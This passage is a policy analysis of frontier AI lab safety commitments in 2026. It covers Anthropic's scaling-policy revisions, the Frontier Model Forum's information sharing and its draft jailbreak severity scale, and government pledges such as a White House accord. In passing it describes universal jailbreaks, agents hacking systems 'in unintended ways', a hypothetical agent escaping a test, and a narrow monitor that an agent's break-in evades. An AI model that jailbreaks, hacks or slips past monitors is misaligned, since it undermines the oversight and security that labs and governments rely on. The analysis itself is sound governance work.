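Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers learn far more from this than from a bare statement that a model is below a threshold.

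Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If careful labs paused and others did not, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed a similar concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* adds a political reason, the lack of federal agreement on AI regulation.

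Anthropic feared that its promise would force it to pause while a reckless rival overtook it. It gave up the promise before this happened, conceding that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's defenders can say that withdrawing a promise early is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for this, but argues that it still broke promises on which people had relied, and that labs and governments will now find it harder to trust one another. In a companion piece, he finds that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility (thezvi).

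The critics have the stronger argument about trust. When a lab promises unconditionally to pause, its rivals know it will not race past a certain point. They learn much less from a promise that depends on the lab's own estimate of everyone else's progress. Whether Anthropic was right to drop the unconditional promise is a separate question. It depends on whether a pause by one leading lab would have slowed the others or only removed a careful competitor.

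### What Anthropic did after the rewrite

In its later revisions, Anthropic twice redefined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. By July, Anthropic required the overall pace of progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The threshold would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

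Anthropic appears to have changed its own threshold, but it then declared that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the 2025 policy, a model capable of dramatic acceleration would have needed security strong enough to protect its weights from hostile states. The 2026 policy has no such absolute requirement, only the two conditional promises to delay.

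Anthropic still slowed down somewhat. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström imagines that there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

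### Is there a race to the top?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. According to his follow-up essay, other labs can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and responsible practices attract talented people, whom rivals also want. When a recruit says that a practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

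The mechanism is believable, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei describes it without naming a practice or a company, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading lab and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that speeding up the field to spread safety practices is a bad trade if the practices at the "top" are still inadequate.

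OpenAI's first framework is good evidence for the race to the top. It appeared within three months of Anthropic's, had a similar structure, and no law or international deadline required it. Even Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks (thezvi). But the British government had also asked labs for policies, and two labs could have drawn on METR's ideas without copying each other. Google DeepMind's framework is weaker evidence because it came out only days before the Seoul summit.

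The summit deadline is the simpler explanation for why Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks. They had already had 17 months to follow Anthropic's example, but all four published in the month their Seoul promise was due. Anthropic influenced them indirectly, since its policy helped establish what a framework looked like before the governments in Seoul asked everyone for one.

Since 2025, law has been a more likely cause of many changes than labs following one another. The November 2025 edition of METR's template marks which passages come from the EU code, which from California's SB 53, and which from neither, and it draws mainly on the code. But GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a practice that starts at one lab can become a legal requirement for its rivals. The Hugging Face break-in is enough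 to explain OpenAI's rewrite of its framework in August 2026.

Loosening has spread to other labs less than critics of version 3.0 might have feared. Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, added a lower tier of risk levels.

The clearest recent case of a rival following a first mover concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in his September essay. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment within days. The White House accord that encouraged similar steps came later that month, so the order of events in this case favours the race to the top, though matching a pledge is much easier than giving outsiders that access. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

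## Drafting a common standard in the Frontier Model Forum

Labs that copy one another's policies end up with similar documents that define the dangers differently. To agree on one definition, they have to write it together, and since 2023 several of the largest labs have been able to do so through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum publishes shared vocabulary and advice and runs a private channel through which labs can warn one another. In November 2026 it released a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

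### How the Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. Their announcement opened membership to companies that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint projects. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The same six firms were members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI was not a member, so a text that every member accepts does not necessarily cover every leading lab.

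Meserole described the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit. It has the tax status of an American trade association and a policy against lobbying. By June 2026 it had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. The companies that would have to follow the Forum's standards therefore help pay for its work, which is a good reason to check whom its advice favours.

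The Forum's three mandates are to share information about risks, develop best practices for the industry, and advance the science of AI safety. Its five workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and the labs' safety frameworks.

The workstreams publish much of their work as issue briefs, short papers that define terms or recommend practices. For its brief on types of evaluation, the Frontier Model Forum started from the public literature and added input from safety experts at its member firms. Its cyber workstream also draws on academics and government. Experts review everything this workstream produces before release, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, because a paper about AI-assisted hacking could help hackers. This process is much shorter than ISO's, which has three rounds of national voting, but it gives outsiders less say in the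 result.

The Forum also writes longer technical reports on how its members put their frameworks into practice. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that every member has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also notes that members find it hard to set thresholds for that risk and to decide which safeguards are enough.

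A more formal text is in progress at INCITS, an American committee that writes information technology standards. Meserole pointed Congress to the committee's project for a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". He said the Forum contributes to standards efforts, but did not say what it had contributed to this one.

### The information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate from the start to build a secure way for companies to share information about AI risks, but it took 20 months to produce an agreement. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member firms spent the last year of that period defining what the firms could share and setting up legal protections. Rivals need these protections because competition law limits what they may tell one another. In the meantime, the Forum took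 the more modest step of helping to alert researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

All the members signed the agreement, which covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats:** people who try to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, and the methods they use.
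- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

These categories suit attacks on models better than accidents that models cause. A lab whose agent escaped from a test would probably have to describe the escape as evidence of a capability of concern, because the definition of "threats" covers only attacks on the models.

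The agreement also limits how a lab can use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a lab may use a rival's warning to create training data that fixes a known safety gap in its own model, improve its filters, design tests or prepare for an incident. It may not use the warning just to make its model more capable.

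In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, in biology and cybersecurity. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gave no examples.

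Outsiders have little way to check this because the agreement is not public. They cannot see whether a firm must share a discovery, how quickly it must do so, or what happens if it misuses a rival's information. The Forum does not say in its two accounts how many warnings members exchanged or which firms sent them, so outsiders cannot distinguish a firm that sent dozens of warnings from one that only received them.

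Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical time between a warning and a fix without helping them.

In February the Forum said it would pilot sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this and was also exploring what to share with governments. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law lets companies share.

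The May brief also recommends narrowly defining the incidents that labs must report to governments, with input from the companies that would have to report them. Near misses and minor incidents would usually go through voluntary channels. The Forum sensibly argues that broad definitions could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and that companies would share less with one another if each warning might trigger a legal duty.

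The advice also suits companies that would prefer to report less. California's reporting threshold was already so high that the Hugging Face break-in two months later didn't meet it, and a voluntary channel among six companies is a poor substitute for telling the authorities.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's main models, went off the market in June 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" led the US government to shut it down. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, describes the episode as a brief suspension driven by export controls. By July, Anthropic had made the model available worldwide again.

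The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text makes a model answer many different forbidden requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. A narrow jailbreak works on only a few. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. An official who hears only that someone has jailbroken a model therefore cannot tell how dangerous the jailbreak is.

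Anthropic argued for a common scale because labs and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. A scale, it wrote, would let them discuss the risk in consistent terms. Anthropic also stood to benefit. If officials had already accepted a scale on which narrow jailbreaks usually rate low, it would have had a stronger argument for keeping Fable 5 available. That is a reason to look closely at what lowers a rating, though it doesn't make the scale a bad idea.

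Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 already contained the main idea of the scale, which is to judge the danger of an answer partly by whether an attacker could get it elsewhere. The model runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic wants them to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If many other models could find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that someone can fix it.

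The classifiers also block many harmless requests, which Anthropic accepts. It set them to block anything that does not look very clearly safe, with a wider safety margin than for its earlier models. A lab that could show that the remaining jailbreaks were minor might be able to narrow that margin.

### From Anthropic's draft to the Forum's

Anthropic announced the scale when it brought Fable 5 back. According to Resilient Cyber, it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme for using AI to find and fix software flaws. They modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 and helps companies decide which to fix first. In July, Anthropic published what it called an early draft.

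The Forum's version 1.0 followed in November. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write the second. One probably grew out of the other, since four of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google) were already working on Anthropic's draft in the summer.

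| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain; breadth of capability gain | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How easily an attacker can use it | Ease of weaponisation; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Range of scores | 0 to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 on every axis |
| Final rating | Five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | From low to critical |
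| How the scores combine | Add all four; assessors may raise the result but not lower it | Add severity and likelihood; capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling |
| If capability gain is zero | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Ordinary security practices apply |
| Status | Early draft, open to feedback | Open for comment until 21 December 2026; not yet for use |

Both drafts cover only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

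Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the top score if it produces work at the level of a human expert, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. Output that is mostly wrong scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.

In the Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the top score means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. A jailbreak of a mediocre model could therefore score differently under the two definitions. It might remove all the model's safeguards and still produce nothing that would impress an expert. That jailbreak would not get a 4 under Anthropic's draft, but it might get a 3 under the Forum's, as long as the model offered attackers at least something new.

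The second axis is breadth, or scope. Anthropic gives a zero to a jailbreak that works on only one software flaw. The Forum gives a zero to one that works on a single action or target, and a 3 to one that works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malicious software.

The remaining two axes measure how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem. One rates how much skill and effort an attacker needs once they know the method. In the Forum's version, a jailbreak that an expert has to steer scores 0, and one that lets a novice automate an attack with little effort scores 3. The other rates how hard the method is to find. A public method gets the highest score in both drafts. SecurityBrief UK notes that Anthropic's draft also distinguishes methods that ordinary security testers could find from those that need specialist work.

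Anthropic gives a zero for discoverability if finding the method takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A rating can therefore depend on whether researchers have a safe place to report what they find. AI Frontiers considers current disclosure arrangements broken. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws.

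The biggest difference is in how the scores combine. Suppose a jailbreak gives attackers only a slight advantage but is public, needs no skill and works on almost everything. On the Forum's axes, it might score 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the others. Adding these would give 10 out of 12, close to the top of the scale. The Forum's ceiling is meant to prevent this. Anthropic's draft has no such ceiling, so a jailbreak that adds little capability could still get a high rating.

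A jailbreak that gives attackers a very large advantage against only one target, and that only experts with expensive equipment can find or use, might score 3 for capability gain and 0 on everything else. Its total would be 3 out of 12, but the Forum's floor should stop anyone from dismissing it as minor. Anthropic relies on its assessors' judgement in this kind of case. They may raise a rating if, for instance, the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, the lab has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or combining it with another jailbreak makes it much worse.

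The Forum's approach should make it easier for two assessors to reach the same rating, because less depends on their discretion. Anthropic's approach allows for cases that nobody foresaw. Its rule that judgement can only raise a rating also makes it harder for a lab to understate the severity of a jailbreak of its own model. A lab that wanted a low rating would have to give a low score for capability gain earlier in the process.

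### How a rating falls when the model has not changed

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used free logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, then rates that jailbreak at different dates.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak would then have given an attacker something they could not get elsewhere, so it scores well above zero for capability gain and receives a more severe rating. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker already has. Its capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0.

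Invented scores show how abrupt the drop is. In 2021 an assessor might have given the jailbreak 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it finds only one flaw, and 1 each for ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The total would have been 6, and the assessor could have raised the final level because the flaw is new, hard to find and present in so much software. Today the assessor would give 0 for capability gain and not count the other scores, even if the model's answer were identical.

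Anthropic's scale rates a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's existing options, whereas CVSS rates the flaw itself, which is why Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 it received in 2021. Anthropic's measure is more useful to a security team deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because there is little urgency in stopping a model from revealing something that any scanner can find.

But the measure makes one lab's ratings depend on what other labs release. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's version counts other AI models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's alternatives. Suppose that lab A's model can write an attack program that no other tool can match. A jailbreak that unlocks this ability deserves a high rating. If lab C then releases an equally capable model with no filters, the jailbreak's rating drops to zero. The new rating is accurate, because attackers can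 use C's model instead, but it also means that A's problem appears to shrink when C behaves recklessly. The escape clauses in some labs' frameworks have the same weakness.

A rating on this kind of scale also needs a date, since a zero from 2026 may not mean the same as a zero from 2028. The assessor has to know what every other available tool can do at the time. A jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and the Forum stresses that labs should deal with it through their usage policies and the usual ratings for software flaws.

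### Why this subject moved quickly

The Forum published its version about four months after Anthropic's draft, which was fast compared with the 20 months it needed for the information-sharing agreement. The explanation that follows is an analysis of the drafts and the events around them, not the labs' own account.

The government had suspended one company's model because of a jailbreak, and the other companies' models have jailbreaks too, so any lab could have been next. One of the people who wrote the AI Frontiers article had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models by combining simple public methods. Without a shared scale, each lab would have had to persuade officials on its own that its case was minor.

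The subject is also narrow. The scale covers one kind of misuse and rates a jailbreak only after someone has found it. It doesn't require anyone to predict what future models will do. The labs' safety frameworks cover a much larger subject, and the labs have not agreed what to compare a model with when applying the thresholds in them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that the industry might benefit from a common approach. For jailbreaks, both drafts use the same baseline, which is whatever is available at the time.

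CVSS also saved the labs time. Security teams already use it every day to combine several scores into one rating and decide what to fix first. The labs had to decide what to measure in a jailbreak, but they did not have to invent the idea of a severity rating or explain why one would be useful.

Finally, the labs give up very little by agreeing. Neither draft obliges a lab to delay a model, withdraw it or reveal how it was made. A shared scale could even save labs money if it leads governments to allow a model to stay on sale or lets a lab block fewer harmless requests. A critical rating might embarrass a lab, but news of a serious jailbreak would probably do that anyway.

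For the same reasons, the scale would be a poor guide to how quickly the labs could agree on something harder. Business Standard's *AI jailbreak* reports that the Forum still intends to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, and the Forum advises against relying on it for now. A useful test would be to have several labs and some independent researchers rate the same jailbreaks without consulting one another, and see whether their ratings match. Agreement would be harder to reach if a later version said what a lab must do about a critical jailbreak, such as withdraw the model until it has a fix. The labs would then have to agree on when to stop selling a product, which is where their own frameworks differ most.

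## Pledges that governments convene

Governments have arranged four pledges on frontier AI since 2023: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026. Governments can get signatures from companies that belong to no industry body. For example, xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but its founder, Elon Musk, signed the September 2026 accord alongside the heads of several labs that are.

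### How a government gets rivals to sign one text

The White House began with personal invitations. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House. At the companies' request, the White House held a further meeting, on cybersecurity. In July, seven companies announced their commitments together. Inviting chief executives instead of policy staff helps because they can commit their companies on the spot and their absence is conspicuous.

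A fixed date puts pressure on labs to agree, because a lab that still objects the night before a ceremony must either sign or explain to reporters why it did not. The date also limits how much the drafters can settle. They tend to drop a disputed point or replace it with a promise to keep working on it, and in both of the 2026 pledges the signatories promise to develop standards later.

Governments can also give companies a reason to sign. In 2023 the White House announced the commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, so companies had a reason to look cooperative before the rules arrived. In 2026 the incentive was nearly the opposite, because a lab that signed could hope that Washington would go on letting it regulate itself. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, President Trump opposed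 AI legislation, and the accord was a stopgap in its place. The labs' incentive is an inference from these circumstances, not a reported bargain. Signing also brought public recognition. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Trump gathered the executives around one White House table, compared their one-page text to "a constitution" and praised their "tremendous self-policing".

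Outsiders rarely see the drafts of a pledge, but an example shows how seeking more signatures can weaken one. Suppose a government wants six labs to sign, and its draft forbids them to release a model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it. Four labs accept and two refuse. The government can keep the clause and publish the pledge with four names, or it can change the clause to say that labs "should work with" an outside evaluator. If it insists on six names, the wording can be no stronger than the most reluctant lab will accept. The other four have little reason to object, since they can still do more on their own.

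### The four texts side by side

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Convener | President Biden | The British and South Korean governments | President Trump | President Macron |
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | 6 companies and Trump | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil-society groups |
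| Main duties | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect weights, develop ways to mark AI-made content | Publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | Run internal controls, and have an internal team, an outsider and a board committee check them | Disclose risks, allow independent tests, report serious incidents, be able to shut models down |
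| Strength of wording | "Commit to" | Mostly "will" | "Should", with a closing statement that the companies are "committed" | "Commit to", in the French presidency's summary |
| Outside checks | External red-teaming | Each company explains how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | An external auditor or evaluator | Qualified independent experts |
| Deadlines | None | A framework by the summit in France (February 2025) | None in the text; the first dates came on 3 December | None announced |

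The verb in a pledge is a poor guide to how demanding the pledge is. The Seoul signatories "will" explain how outsiders are involved in assessing their models, but a company that involves no outsiders can meet this pledge by saying so. The same text contains the strongest duty in the table, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

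Sixteen companies, among them Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed this pledge even though it contains the strongest duty, probably because each company set its own thresholds. The governments only had to get each company to agree to write down how much risk was too much, rather than get all 16 to agree on one answer, and they gave the companies nearly nine months to do it.

The Seoul text also specified what companies had to publish and by when, so anyone could check whether a company had published its framework on time. As an earlier section described, four large companies published theirs in the month they were due. TVC News reports that governments and companies had also agreed to use the same summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to define risk thresholds that would require international action. The summit did not define them. Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity", and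 Britain declined to sign its declaration (a different text from the Paris Call of 2026), complaining that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

The 2023 commitments had no such test. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that they contained no explicit rules and mostly concerned the future. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

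These pledges showed their weakness when the presidency changed hands. In November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under Trump, and only some explicitly said they would. Inflection said its commitments stood, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment is not the same as withdrawing, and FedScoop could not tell how much of the companies' safety work was due to the pledge in the first place. But companies have less reason to report on a promise they made to a president once that president leaves office.

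### How the White House accord came about

The Trump administration had tried to bring the labs together before the accord. On 4 August 2026 the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Smaller labs were unhappy that the resulting framework stayed private. Trump, by contrast, published the accord on the first evening on Truth Social, his social media site.

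The companies wrote at least part of the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the AI leaders had drafted a list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who helped host the meeting, called the result "a statement of principles" and stressed that it was voluntary.

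AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists the people who signed alongside Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at the company's developer conference that day.

Trump, who now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", posted the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball and the Cato Institute call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

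### The four layers

The accord is 308 words long, according to the opinion blog AI Central. Most of it describes four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", a clear reference to the summer's incidents.
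2. **An internal team.** The company gives a team the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

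The companies also promise to meet to set standards and best practices. They say that it may make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, and that they are committed to the steps whether or not anyone requires them.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it improves on promises that apply only before release. The layers also back each other up. If engineers ignore a warning, the internal team can report it to directors, and if that team ignores it too, the outsider can still go to the board.

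### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord does not settle how strictly an auditor should interpret "operating as intended". Suppose a lab builds a monitor that raises an alarm whenever one of its agents contacts a government website. An auditor tests it 100 times, and it works every time. An agent then breaks into a private company, and no alarm sounds. The monitor operated as the lab intended, and the audit was accurate. A less strict auditor could sign off on the monitor, but a strict one could object that the controls are supposed to prevent all unintended hacking, so a monitor this narrow fails in its purpose.

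The signatories also did not agree on who does the checking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs, and a company could comply by choosing the cheaper one.

Much else is open. The four layers do not say:

- which models are capable enough to count as "frontier";
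- how much access the outsider gets, or who may dismiss one who gives bad news;
- whether the company must publish any findings;
- how dangerous a model must be before the company has to delay or withdraw it.

The last omission, a threshold at which work must stop, is the most important. Under the accord, a lab that monitors a model, discovers that it is dangerous and reports this to the board must then see that the issue is "remediated", but it does not have to stop work in the meantime. By this measure the Seoul commitments, signed more than two years earlier, were stricter.

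The companies announced no means of enforcement. Scribner and colleagues reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball noted that Trump's list of agencies that could deal with people who misuse models included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. A later section discusses whether the commission could act on a broken promise.

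### The deadlines set on 3 December

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX (for xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported the results of the meeting, citing a White House statement.

| By | What each company is to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "Agreed to" |
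| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim to" |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company that doesn't have an auditor has missed a deadline.

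The deadlines are in an awkward order, though, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls. If a company uses all the time it has, its auditor will have no finished standard to audit against in January. The board committee's review is due on the same day as the standards, so the directors may be judging compliance with rules finished that day. The first reviews will therefore probably show that the companies have set up the right structures, but they can't show much about whether the structures work.

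The wording about the board is the mildest. The companies agree to hire auditors but only aim to have a board committee meet, so a company whose committee does not meet has not broken the agreement. The text also does not make clear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one that each sets for itself. The word "internal" suggests separate minimums. A single minimum would require the six to write a common standard in less than two months, which would be remarkable.

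### Was the text weakened to win signatures?

AI Central compares the accord with what its most demanding signatories had asked for shortly before they signed it, and concludes that the labs signed something weaker than any of them had publicly demanded.

| What the lab had asked for | What the accord says about it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: slow down the development of frontier models | Nothing |
| Anthropic: outside evaluators who work inside the labs | An external "auditor or evaluator", with no terms of access |
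| Anthropic: common safety standards | The companies will meet to establish them |
| OpenAI: binding federal rules | It "may make sense" to make laws or regulations later |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes a federal framework. Khan (2026) reviews it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, in a paper also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. According to Khan, the framework's main requirements include evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports and third-party audits. Only the audits have a clear counterpart in the accord. In September OpenAI also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, AI Central reports.

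The accord is weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. AI Central's claim about "any of them" goes further than its evidence, which covers only those two labs' demands. Nvidia, Meta, Google and xAI may have signed exactly what they wanted.

It is harder to say who weakened the text. Trump's views are enough to explain why the requests for a slowdown and a federal licensing law are missing. He opposes AI legislation and had vowed that morning not to "stifle" the technology, so he probably would not have hosted a ceremony for either request, even if all six companies had wanted it. The less enthusiastic companies could also have weakened the text, since the host wanted all six to take part. The audits are more likely vague because the companies disagreed or ran out of time, since Trump had no obvious objection to a paragraph on what auditors may see. Without the earlier drafts, neither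 explanation is certain.

AI Central argues, more cynically, that the companies gave up nothing because every signatory already operates all four layers, and that they hope lawmakers will one day copy the accord into law. Smaller rivals would then have to pay for auditors and committees that the big labs already have. AI Central adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who attended the lunch that day, has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out.

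Parts of this theory are plausible, but its premise looks too strong. AP says only that the companies already take "some" of the steps in some form, or had promised to. If all six already had a suitable internal team and an external auditor, it would be strange for them to agree in December to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. The accord would also be a poor way to hurt small rivals. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and its duties are worded so loosely that a small lab could meet them cheaply. A company trying to burden its competitors with paperwork would want far more detailed requirements.

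Other critics object to the approach itself. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing" just after the labs had disclosed a series of hacking incidents.

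### The case for the accord

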